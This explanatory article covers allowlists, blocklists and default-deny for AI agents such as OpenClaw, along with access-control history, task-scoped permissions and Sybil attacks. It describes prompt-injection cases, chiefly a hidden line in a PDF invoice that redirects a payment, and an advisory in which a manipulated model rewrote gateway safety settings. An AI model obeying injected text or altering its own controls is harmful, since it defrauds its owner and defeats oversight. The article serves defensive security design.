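# Allowlists and Blocklists in the Security of AI Assistants and Messaging Bots

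## How an AI assistant decides what to accept and what to do

Allowlists and blocklists are the two basic ways to specify what a computer system will accept. A blocklist forbids what it names and lets everything else through, while an allowlist permits only what it names. Firewalls and spam filters used both long before AI agents existed. The choice matters more for these agents, which are language models connected to tools, because their output causes actions such as running a command or sending an email. An agent that reads messages from outside and can act on its owner's computer needs rules about who may talk to it and what it may do, and somebody has to decide how those rules treat unforeseen cases.

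OpenClaw is a useful agent to study closely because its developers document its rules in detail and outsiders have studied its failures. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it, under another name, in November 2025. The software is free, and OpenClaw describes it as a "self-hosted gateway", meaning that the owner runs one program on a personal machine or server to link chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack to an AI assistant. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it had more than 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch under its present name in January 2026.

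### One message and four checks

Suppose a message arrives on Telegram with a PDF and the words "pay the attached invoice". A component called an adapter, one for each chat platform, receives it and passes it to the gateway, the central process, which puts it in a queue. Another component combines standing instructions, earlier conversation and the new message into a prompt and submits it to the language model. If the text the model returns contains a tool call, a structured request to run a command or open a web page, the software carries it out. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the model's output as "itself a control signal", which they see as a break with ordinary software. Attackers who cannot change an ordinary program have to find a bug in it, but they may not need a bug to attack an assistant if they can influence what its model reads.

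A rule can stop the invoice at four points on this path.

Before the model sees a message, the adapter checks the sender's account against a list of approved accounts. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for private messages: ignore them all, accept only listed accounts, accept anyone, or use pairing (the default), in which a stranger gets a short code and the bot ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. To accept anyone, the owner has to add a wildcard to the list, an asterisk that matches every account, so opening the bot to the public takes a deliberate step.

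If a stranger sent the invoice message, it goes no further. If the owner or an approved colleague sent it, it reaches the agent, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority over those tools. Identifying the sender does not establish what the assistant may do for them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies, where a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder may take. OpenClaw's *Security*, a document from January 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot, gives an early example. On the bot's first day, a friendly tester asked it to list the owner's home directory and share the result, and it posted the whole directory structure to a group chat.

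The text check governs what the model reads, which includes more than the sender's message. Chat apps attach quoted messages, thread history and details of forwarded posts. By default, OpenClaw passes all of this on, including text written by people whom the sender check would refuse, but the owner can limit this to text from approved senders. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes how the software extracts the PDF's text and places it between markers that label it as untrusted external content. The markers don't block any of the text, and blocking it would hardly be possible here, since the agent must read the amount and the account number to pay the invoice.

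When the model proposes an action, the tool check applies. Part of this check is a list of the tools the agent has, on which a denial always overrides a permission. A sample configuration in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* gives a family assistant the tool for reading files and denies it the tools for writing them, running commands and using a browser. That assistant could summarise the invoice but not pay it. However, OpenClaw's *Policy as code* acknowledges that tool lists filter by name and ignore side effects, so an agent without the file-writing tool can still write files if it has a command line. Commands therefore have a separate list, described in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, but on the owner's machine its default setting runs every command without asking anyone.

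The last check is on the destination of egress, the network traffic that leaves the machine. An agent paying an invoice needs to contact the bank but not a file-sharing site, though a manipulated agent might try to contact one. OpenClaw leaves this check to the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Network proxy*, the software can route its web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that enforces rules about destinations, but the owner must supply and configure the proxy, and programs that OpenClaw launches may bypass it.

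NVIDIA offers a stricter arrangement called NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lists five groups of destinations that the sandbox may reach by default, including OpenClaw's own sites and a registry of software packages. GitHub is not on the list, and neither are the messaging platforms until the owner enables them. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted host, the sandbox blocks the connection and shows the owner the host, the port and the program that tried to connect. If the owner approves, the host joins the list for that session. The invoice would wait until the owner approved the bank's address. An owner who finds this tiresome can choose a "Personal" setting that opens the ordinary web ports to almost any address, but NVIDIA warns that an agent could then send workspace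 data to an arbitrary service without prompting anyone.

### Lists, defaults and the items nobody listed

All four checks have the same logical form. Let U be the set of all items that could come up at one check, such as every account that could send a message or every command that the machine could run. Blocklists and allowlists are both subsets of U. A blocklist B permits an item x exactly when x is not in B, and an allowlist A permits x exactly when x is in A.

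Suppose an owner puts twelve accounts known to be friendly in A and three known to be a nuisance in B. The allowlist and the blocklist both admit the twelve and refuse the three. The blocklist also admits all other accounts in U, while the allowlist refuses them. So if no item is on both lists, the two methods differ only in their default, which is how they treat an item on neither list. Security engineers call the two options default-allow and default-deny.

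This difference matters because U is large and keeps growing. Anyone can register a new chat account, and installing a program adds new commands. A new item is not on any list yet, so the default decides whether it is allowed. An attacker who knows that a bot uses a blocklist only needs an item that the list's author has not seen.

Most real systems keep both lists and state the default separately. *Permissions*, the software company Docker's documentation for agents built with its tools, describes a system that checks for a matching denial first, then for a matching permission, and leaves anything else to the session's general mode. Because denials are checked first, an item on both lists is refused. With an allowlist A and a blocklist B, the system refuses x if x is in B, permits x if x is in A and not in B, and otherwise applies a default D, which can be "permit", "refuse" or "ask". If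 D is "ask", the remaining items make up an ask-list, and a person or another model decides on them.

OpenClaw offers five modes for commands, and they differ mainly in D:

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Command on no list |
|---|---|---|
| deny | refuse | refuse |
| allowlist | run | refuse |
| ask | run | ask a person |
| auto | run | an automated reviewer permits it once, refuses it or asks a person |
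| full (default on the owner's machine) | run | run |

If a mode requires a person's answer and nobody can be reached, the software refuses unless the owner has chosen otherwise. A wildcard, by contrast, makes A equal to U, so the allowlist admits everything even though it still looks like an allowlist in the settings file.

OpenClaw's developers had to replace a blocklist with an allowlist. The software gave the model a tool for changing some of the gateway's settings, and a blocklist that the developers maintained by hand was meant to keep it away from the dangerous ones. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), new versions added settings faster than the developers added entries to the list, and a manipulated model could write to settings that controlled command execution, network behaviour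 and the forwarding of credentials. The changes could survive a restart. GitHub rates the flaw as high severity. The fix, in version 2026.4.23, was an allowlist that permitted changes to a narrow group of settings for prompts, models and mentions and rejected all others. The current version of the tool cannot write settings at all.

The old blocklist went out of date through ordinary development, without an attacker defeating it. Blocklists inside products probably fail this way more often than through attack, because the people who add a feature are often not thinking about the list.

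### Why the rule has to sit outside the model

Owners can give the model simple rules in plain English, such as "pay only invoices from known suppliers" or "never share passwords". These rules help, but they fail as a security control because of prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow the instructions of someone other than its user.

An invoice that the owner sends to the assistant as a PDF may contain a line, perhaps in white letters on a white page, stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and giving a new account number. The owner never sees the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the owner's request and the standing rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data within one stream. If the model believes the line, it will pay the wrong account while appearing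 to do what the owner asked. Checking the sender does not help, because the owner sent the message.

Models have become much better at ignoring this kind of text. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. The contest counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so the figures leave out harm the agent didn't hide. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 140 attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one success. Independence is a crude assumption that may make the defence look stronger than it is, because people learn from failed attempts. OpenClaw also cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art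 defences once attackers adapt to them.

Unlike a model, ordinary code cannot be persuaded to ignore a rule. If an agent's list of allowed tools omits the payment tool, no text in a PDF can add it. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* therefore calls for a "security box", a set of fixed rules outside the agent that every interaction with the world must pass through. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, take the same approach in guidance of September 2026, written with three AWS specialists. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes them: "The model is never the control." They consider default-deny at the point where an agent calls a tool the most critical design pattern for agents. They also want the system to filter data by the user's own permissions before the model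 sees any of it, so that the model cannot reveal data the user isn't allowed to see. In AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse adds that a model can break rules even without an attacker, because the same prompt can produce a compliant answer on one request and a violation on the next.

Several products already work this way. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the program enforces the permission rules. Anthropic tells users that their written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

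Code outside the model also has a weakness, as the changed bank details show. Once the model has accepted the false line, its tool call looks like any other payment. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the software has no basis for telling such a call from one the owner intended. A rule that permits any use of the payment tool lets the false payment through, while a rule that permits payments only to six named accounts stops it. The choice of items in U therefore matters a great deal, because a list of tools can be too coarse where a list of payees would work. AWS sells a gateway that inspects individual parameters of a tool call for this sort of check.

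Code also has bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories, published notices of security flaws, against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads, and most of the rest recorded failures in the software around it. OpenClaw closes reports as no-action if they show a prompt injection without a bypass of some rule in code, so the low count does not show that prompt injection is a minor problem. Still, developers can find a flaw in the surrounding software, fix it and check the fix, as they did with the settings list, whereas nobody can yet patch a model so that it is never misled by a false line in a PDF. AWS expects that specialised AI agents may one day take over some of the box's fixed rules, but only after experience and evaluation have shown that they decide better.

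OpenClaw's developers agree with most of this. They rank their defences as identity first, scope next and model last: decide who can talk to the bot, then where it can act, and assume that someone can manipulate the model. They say most failures "are not exotic exploits" but cases where someone messages the bot and it does what they ask. The default settings are strict about identity, since strangers have to pair, but loose about scope, since commands run on the owner's machine without approval, the sandbox is optional and no proxy filters destinations until the owner sets one up. The developers say the command setting is intentional, a convenience for a single trusted operator, and it is reasonable for someone who gives the agent only their own text. But they also warn that even when only the owner can message the bot, any web page, email or attachment it reads can carry hostile instructions.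 If an owner on the default settings forwards the doctored invoice, the message passes the identity check, and the model's own judgement is then the main remaining defence against the invoice's instructions being run as commands.

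## The argument for refusing by default

OpenClaw's default settings follow default-deny, the traditional advice of security engineers, for senders but not for commands. The advice is about sixty years old, and the reasons people have given for it do not all apply in the same situations.

### From Multics to Marcus Ranum

The idea comes from time-sharing in the 1960s, when many people shared one large computer and kept their files on it. Edward Glaser, who worked at MIT on a time-sharing system called Multics, suggested in 1965 that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. Two years later, Glaser explained in *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* that every Multics file had an access-control list, which listed its authorised users and specified how each could use it.

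Jerome Saltzer, also at MIT, wrote down the reasons in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974), where he listed basing access on permission rather than exclusion as the first of five design principles. In 1975 Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight principles, called it "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to Glaser. The computer scientist Fabio Massacci writes in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that the eight principles shaped decades of security research, but he disputes this one.

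Saltzer also broke the rule once and admitted it in a footnote. A Multics list could grant a file to everyone on a project and deny it to one member, Smith, because listing every member except Smith would have been clumsy. Anyone who joins the project later can then open the file without anybody having considered whether they should, a drawback Saltzer doesn't spell out in the footnote.

By 2005 the advice was old and, according to the firewall inventor Marcus Ranum, few people followed it. Ranum's essay that year, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, ranks "Default Permit", Ranum's name for default-allow, first. "Enumerating Badness", which means listing every known bad thing in order to block it, is second. Ranum's main example is the early network administrators who blocked three risky kinds of incoming connection and let everything else through. Whenever someone found a hole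 in another service, the administrators had to block that service before an attacker used the hole. Ranum considers this kind of arms race a symptom of choosing the wrong default.

The essay also gives an example of the alternative. The client on an online banking project wanted to detect known attacks and divert them, but Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed web address on the site and divert all other traffic to a locked-down server. Ranum says the site held up over time. This is one consultant's account of one site, but it shows that the approach requires somebody to know every address that a legitimate customer could request.

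### The four premises

Saltzer's reasons and Ranum's combine into an argument with four premises:

- The set of harmful items is open and keeps growing.
- The set of items the owner needs is small, and the owner can know it.
- A wrong refusal comes to light because someone complains, while a wrong permission stays silent.
- The designer should have to justify access, not refusal.

The last is a rule about how to work, but the others are factual claims, any of which can be false for a particular system.

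Ranum compared the two kinds of list using a personal computer as an example. In 2005 Ranum had about 30 programs installed, while a typical antivirus package detected more than 75,000 viruses, so a blocklist needed about 2,500 entries for each entry on an allowlist. Ranum also cited analysts' estimates of 200 to 700 new threats a month, which would add roughly 7 to 23 entries to the blocklist every day. The allowlist would change only when Ranum installed something.

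These figures are more than twenty years old, and blocklists now have far more programs to cover. eSecurity Planet's *Whitelisting vs Blacklisting* reports that the testing institute AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, six times the whole list of 2005. The two counts may not be comparable, since one may treat a slightly altered copy of an old virus as new and the other may not. But a blocklist that matches exact files needs a new entry for each altered copy. A blocklist that caught 99.9% of the new programs on the day they appeared would still miss about 450 of them.

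Gary McGraw, then at the software consultancy Cigital, took up Ranum's argument in a November 2005 magazine column and called the list of possible dangerous things infinite. The argument holds even if that list is finite, as long as new harmful items appear before the blocklist's author hears of them.

There is a good objection to Ranum's ratio. In a comment on *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (2011), a debate between Bruce Schneier and Ranum, a reader named Kurt Wismer complained that people who argue this way compare one person's programs with the whole world's malware. Legitimate programs also appear worldwide all the time, and Wismer said that data from allowlist vendors showed them outnumbering malicious ones by orders of magnitude. A fairer comparison would be between the programs a person installs and the malware that person encounters.

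Wismer is right that the ratio mixes two scales, but the two lists have different jobs. An owner's allowlist has to cover only what that owner runs, while a blocklist has to cover whatever anyone might send. The allowlist's advantage disappears when one list must serve everybody. A company that keeps a single allowlist for millions of customers has to track most of the legitimate software in the world, and it may be worse off than the antivirus maker. So the claim that the needed set is small applies to one owner with a particular job to do.

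This is often true within that scope. Schneier points out that listing the people who should be able to enter an office is much easier than listing those who shouldn't. A casino is the opposite case, since it wants to let almost everyone in. McGraw gives the examples of bank tellers, who can carry out only a few kinds of transaction, and receptionists, whose employers list their duties but don't add that they may not sign merger papers.

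The people who grant permissions may not know which ones are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud computing, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub held more privileges than they needed. The needed sets were small in these cases, but the people who granted the permissions evidently did not know what was in those sets or did not think it worth the trouble to find out.

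Saltzer's most practical premise is the one about complaints. If an owner forgets to put a colleague on an assistant's allowlist, the colleague's messages go unanswered, the colleague asks why, and the owner can correct the list the same day. If the owner instead uses a blocklist and forgets to add a former colleague who left on bad terms, nobody complains, so the owner has no reason to look at the list until the former colleague uses the access.

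People do report refusals, but the fix can be worse than the original problem. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) cites a study of system administrators' posts in forums and mailing lists, in which 38.1% of access-denied problems ended with an insecure change that granted too much access. People probably post the harder cases, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. Unlike a wrong refusal, excess access produces no error that would prompt someone to report it.

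Shen and colleagues blame poor error messages for much of this. They found that in five widely used server programs, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the points where the software refuses access write nothing to the log by default, depending on the program. In one example, a user could not download a file, and the log recorded only that the server had denied permission. The administrator tried several changes, some of which opened the server to more people, but the cause was a setting that forbids certain file names. Shen and colleagues then gave 32 administrators six real problems of this kind. The administrators made 27 insecure repairs with the original messages but only one with more informative messages, which also helped them find the cause in 64.2% less time on average.

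Software that refuses by default therefore needs to explain its refusals, as NVIDIA's sandbox already does for blocked connections. Telling an attacker nothing can be useful, but the owner needs to see what the software refused and which rule was responsible.

The premise works as Saltzer intended in PAuth, a system for AI agents described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026). PAuth uses a language model to turn each user's request into rules about permitted tool calls and blocks every call that no rule covers. If the model makes a mistake, the result is usually a missing or wrong rule, so the software blocks a legitimate call and asks the user about it. A harmful call would get through unnoticed only if the faulty rule happened to match its details, such as the recipient and the amount. In tests on 100 tasks with fully specified descriptions, PAuth allowed all 100 without asking the user anything, and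 it blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had designed to go beyond a task. Real requests are usually vaguer, and each gap in the description may lead to an extra question. Users who face too many questions stop reading them, so wrong refusals do harm even when the software reports them properly.

Under a rule of refusing by default, access needs a justification. Saltzer thought that looking for reasons to refuse was the wrong psychological starting point, because in a large system some items will not have been considered carefully. Default-allow leaves those items open. An allowlist entry exists because someone added it, so a reviewer can ask who did so and why. If an assistant has twelve permitted senders, a reviewer has twelve decisions to check. With a blocklist of three names, the reviewer can check three decisions but has no record for the millions of accounts that the list admits.

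This only helps if people take the decisions seriously. Someone or some default setting had granted the over-privileged GitHub workflows their permissions. An allowlist entry that an owner pastes from a sample configuration has no more thought behind it than an omission from a blocklist.

### Every blocklist has a complement

A logical objection to this argument is that the choice between a blocklist and an allowlist looks like a matter of notation, because each can be rewritten as the other. Any blocklist B over a set U permits exactly the same items as an allowlist of every item of U outside B.

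For a fixed and fully known U, the objection is correct. CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, a guide for programmers, uses six options, A to F, of which the first three are acceptable. Forbidding D, E and F has the same result as permitting only A, B and C. If a dangerous option Z then appears without the list's author knowing, the blocklist admits it and the allowlist refuses it, although neither list has changed.

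Let U₀ be the set on the day the owner writes the lists, and let A = U₀ \ B, everything in U₀ that is not in B. When Z appears, the set becomes U₁ = U₀ ∪ {Z}. The blocklist now permits U₁ \ B, which is A together with Z, while the allowlist still permits only A. Somebody could restore the match by adding Z and every later arrival to the allowlist. But a list that automatically adds each new item unless someone has forbidden it is a blocklist, even if it is labeled an allowlist.

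Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, generalize this to rules that test conditions instead of naming items. Suppose one condition is that the sender is in the owner's contacts, and another is that someone has reported the sender for spam. Each can be true or false, which makes four situations, and a policy specifies which of them to permit. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ situations, so ten conditions give 1,024.

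Suppose an allowlist's rules can only test whether conditions are true, as in "permit if the sender is a contact". If it permits a situation, it will still permit it when more conditions become true, because they cannot undo a rule that already applies. A blocklist of the same kind has rules such as "refuse if someone has reported the sender". If it permits a situation, it will still permit it when some of the true conditions become false.

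Masoumzadeh and colleagues show that only two policies have both properties: permit everything and refuse everything. Suppose a policy with both properties permits at least one situation. By the allowlist's property, it also permits the situation in which all conditions are true. Every other situation has fewer true conditions, so by the blocklist's property the policy permits them all. Without the word "not", then, allowlists and blocklists have only those two policies in common.

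The objection applies again once rules can contain "not". Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that permit-only rules with negation can express any policy over a fixed set of conditions, since a policy writer can write one rule for each situation they want to permit. The blocklist above becomes "permit if nobody has reported the sender". Software may store this as an allowlist, with refusal as the official default, but it still admits an account opened a minute ago, because nobody has had time to report it.

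An owner checking a set of rules should therefore ask whether they would admit an item created tomorrow, regardless of what the list is called. A rule with "not" in it often will, and a wildcard always will. A positive condition protects the owner only if outsiders find it hard to meet. "Permit my contacts" is a good rule if only the owner can add contacts, but a poor one if the phone saves every caller automatically.

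### When refusal is the dangerous outcome

Massacci accepts that a system based on permission falls back to refusing when something goes wrong, but asks whether refusing is safe. It was safe in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder could assume without saying so that people used computers to get at information. A user who is refused a file is no worse off, because they still have every file they had before. Software now also controls heating systems, cars and aircraft, where a refusal may leave a physical process running that nobody can stop.

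One of Massacci's cases is an attack on a heating system in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta. A flood of network traffic cut the heaters off from their server, and they kept rebooting to restore the connection until the heating shut down. According to Massacci, the residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had refused manual access as well. The other case is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings, and the software forced the aircraft down. The analogy is loose, since the software was not checking a list of authorised people, but the crash does show that denying a human control can be fatal.

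Messaging bots can have the same problem on a smaller scale. A bot that handles alarms for an elderly man living alone might accept messages only from his daughter, his doctor and the smoke detector, which has its own phone number. If a neighbour smells gas one night and messages the bot from an unlisted number, the bot will ignore the message, as its owner configured it to, and won't alert the daughter.

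The refusal was right in one respect, because a stranger should not be able to give orders to a bot that might be able to unlock the front door. But the allowlist also stopped the neighbour from reaching a human being. The daughter could separate the two by having messages from unknown numbers trigger a plain notification on her phone, without their text ever reaching a model that has tools.

Whether she should do this depends on the odds. Let p be the probability that a message from an unknown number reports a real emergency, L the harm of missing one, and c the harm of a needless alert. Passing the message on is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p > c/(L + c). If missing a gas leak is 10,000 times as bad as being woken for nothing, she should want the alert even when only one such message in 10,000 is genuine. Spam or an attacker deliberately flooding the channel could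 still overwhelm her, so she might cap the number of alerts. The threshold for unlocking the door is higher, because c is then the harm of letting a burglar in.

The example also undermines the premise about complaints. The neighbour may assume that the message got through. If the smoke detector gets a new SIM card with a new number, the bot will ignore its alarms, and the daughter will hear nothing, just as she would if there were no fire. A daily test message from the detector would solve this, because she would notice when it stopped coming.

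Other researchers had already allowed for such cases. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015) gives the example of fire exit doors, which should open by default during a fire, and proposes a system in which the default can vary. The system checks for a default set for the requester, then for the object, then for the type of object, and applies a system-wide default only if it finds none. The owner of an alarm bot could use this to permit by default on the alert channel and refuse by default everywhere else.

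Massacci's objection limits the principle of refusing by default but does not overturn it. Refusing is safe when it leaves things no worse than they were before the request. This is true of most of what a personal assistant does, since an unsent email or an unpaid invoice can usually wait until morning. But if an agent shuts down a server for maintenance and lacks permission to restart it, the refusal leaves the server down, so the agent's owner should grant both permissions or neither.

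### When the premises hold for an AI assistant

Ranum expected critics to object that a large organisation is too complicated for anyone to list all the programs it relies on. He answered that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the technology is doing cannot plan for capacity or disasters either. Daniel Miessler, a security writer who responded soon after the essay appeared, called listing the good things "a great idea" but thought it useless to ordinary administrators. They maintain systems that others wrote and chose, and can barely get a patch installed, let alone change how the whole organisation thinks about security. Miessler wanted Ranum's ideas to go into the design of future products instead.

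Ranum's answer concerns knowledge, while Miessler's complaint is mostly about authority. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has that authority because they can edit the settings file, but an employee who uses an agent that the IT department configured is in the position Miessler describes. Miessler's remedy is still available for agents because they are new and their developers are choosing the defaults now.

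The premise that harmful items form an open set holds for an assistant wherever outsiders can add to the set, for example by registering accounts, publishing web pages, uploading software packages or setting up servers. It fails when a check covers only a few fixed options. If an assistant has five tools, each doing one narrow thing, an owner can examine all five, and forbidding two is the same as permitting the other three. This stops being true when an update adds a sixth tool, as OpenClaw's developers found when their blocklist didn't cover new settings. A single tool that runs arbitrary commands also makes the set open, because the number of possible commands is unlimited.

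The premise that the needed items are few and knowable is less reliable. It fails for the text of messages, because useful content is as unlimited as harmful content. CodePath makes an exception for free text for this reason. Whether the premise holds for senders depends on the assistant's purpose. A family can list its members, but a shop's customer-service bot must accept messages from people nobody has listed.

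For tools and permissions, the difficulty is that people want assistants for jobs they haven't thought of yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they can carry out tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to give them broad sets of tools and credentials at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a case in which limiting a coding agent to read-only access to one code repository would have prevented an attack. But the user's next task was to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might need a different repository. An assistant may need many tools and permissions over a month, but it usually needs few for any one task.

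The premise is much more plausible if the allowlist changes with the task. Companies have traditionally given permissions to roles, such as "accountant", because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. Because the agent never receives any other credentials, it cannot misuse them, however capable it becomes.

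Working out the right permissions is harder than it sounds. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that fixed permission lists can leave out access a task requires while granting sensitive access unrelated to it. There may also be more than one right answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to look for the smallest set of permissions sufficient for each task. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30 to 33% of those in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, there were several such sets. None contained another, and they always authorised different operations. Microsoft's rating scale does not settle the choice, since it gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 functions and one that reaches 11. The paper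 recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

Attackers can also try to influence software that works out permissions from text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than the user intended. The software therefore has to build the allowlist from the owner's words and existing records, before the agent reads anything from outside. For an invoice, it could permit the agent to read one PDF and pay one supplier whose account number is already in the owner's books. If it took the account number from the PDF instead, a forged invoice would put the attacker's account on the allowlist.

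## Why blocking known attackers misses new ones

An owner blocks an account after it has caused trouble or someone else has reported it, so somebody has already received a bad message. The blocklist entry covers only that account, so the person behind it can come back with a new one.

The blocklist is still useful because many nuisance senders won't bother to come back. Its protection against those who do depends on how much money or effort a new account takes.

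### What a new account costs

In a hypothetical example, an attacker buys accounts for $0.50 each, and each account gets 20 messages through to a bot before the owner notices and blocks it. With $100, the attacker can buy 200 accounts and send 4,000 messages. After the owner has blocked all 200, the bot still accepts messages from a new account.

An attacker with a budget B who pays c per account and sends m messages from each can send mB/c messages, at a cost of c/m per message, or 2.5 cents here. This cost doesn't depend on the length of the blocklist, so the owner can only increase it by raising c or lowering m. Even an owner who blocked every account after its first message would receive 200 messages. If one message in 1,000 misled the model into doing something harmful, the original 4,000 messages would succeed four times on average, at $25 per success.

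Now suppose the owner has an allowlist of five people. The attacker can still buy 200 accounts and send 4,000 messages, but the bot discards every message before the model reads it. To get through, the attacker would have to take over or impersonate one of the five, or get hostile text into something one of them passes on, and new accounts don't help much with any of these.

Platforms usually confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of a number for that one text. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published by the University of Cambridge in December 2025, gives the average price over the year to July 2025 as $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.89 for Telegram and $0.08 for Meta. So $0.50 is too low for the two messaging apps and too high for many other platforms. At the WhatsApp price, $100 buys 98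 accounts, which can send 1,960 messages.

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% of the time with another. A buyer who has to pay for failed attempts could therefore pay nearly five times the listed price for each verified account from the first vendor.

Labour used to be part of the cost too, since somebody had to write the messages. The Cambridge team notes that generative AI now lets bots tailor messages to the accounts they address. The sender may also be an AI agent itself. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system for such agents and assumes that attackers can register identities and copy models "at negligible cost". The paper does not measure that cost, but if the assumption is right, c is close to zero for a bot that takes messages from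 any agent.

Companies with large security teams have the same problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who gave Chinese AI laboratories access to its Claude models through networks of fraudulent accounts. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

### One person, many names

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, examines the same problem in peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files for each other. Such a system might keep copies of a file on three machines in case one is hostile, but this helps only if the machines belong to different people. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack. He argues that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a separate participant, an attacker can forge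 extra identities, except under conditions that no large system can meet.

Without a trusted authority, a participant can test a stranger directly or rely on the word of other participants. The only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 50 participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same machine for each test.

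Vouching has similar gaps. Suppose a system accepts anyone for whom q existing members vouch. Once an attacker has q accepted identities, those identities can vouch for any number of others. If the honest members don't test newcomers at the same time, even a single attacker with minimal resources can gain many identities by showing a different one to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

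Strangers can message a bot at any time and nobody tests them all at once, which is the worst case Douceur describes. The bot also relies on phone companies to distinguish people, but they issue numbers to sell phone service, not to certify that each number belongs to a different person. Douceur warns that systems relying on such implicit certification can become insecure when the mechanism changes for unrelated reasons. The arrival of cheap virtual numbers is probably such a change.

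These results apply only to strangers, because Douceur assumes that participants have no direct physical knowledge of each other. An owner who adds five friends to an allowlist has that knowledge and in effect acts as the central authority for a system of six people.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied what a community can do if it cannot stop people from changing names. They modeled this as a game in which a large population of players meets in random pairs each round. Each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the whole history of every name, but a player can switch to a new name for free, and nobody can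 tell that player from a real newcomer.

If players cannot change their names, cooperation is stable as long as everyone cheats whoever misbehaved in the previous round. If they can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect 2 points and return as a newcomer with a clean record. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then one malicious player, or one person who presses the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

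What does work is making newcomers "pay their dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the established player cheats with probability q, and the newcomer cooperates anyway. Cheating another established player gains 1 point, because the cheat gets 2 instead of 1. The price comes in the next round, when the cheat returns under a new name:

- With probability 1 − α the cheat meets an established player, who takes dues with probability q. The cheat then gets −1 instead of 1, which is an average loss of 2q(1 − α).
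- With probability α the cheat meets another newcomer, and can no longer take dues from them. This is an average loss of qα.

The two losses add up to q(2 − α), but the cheat has only a 1 − α chance of staying in the game to suffer them. In a large population, and ignoring mistakes, dues therefore deter cheating when q(1 − α)(2 − α) is at least 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to deter cheating.

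Most of the newcomers who bear this loss have done nothing wrong. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 in this example. Friedman and Resnick prove that if the population is large and players make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore built into a system with free names. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar result in an evolutionary model, where players who judge others by reputation can defeat players who shed their bad names only by seldom cooperating with strangers, which lowers everyone's welfare.

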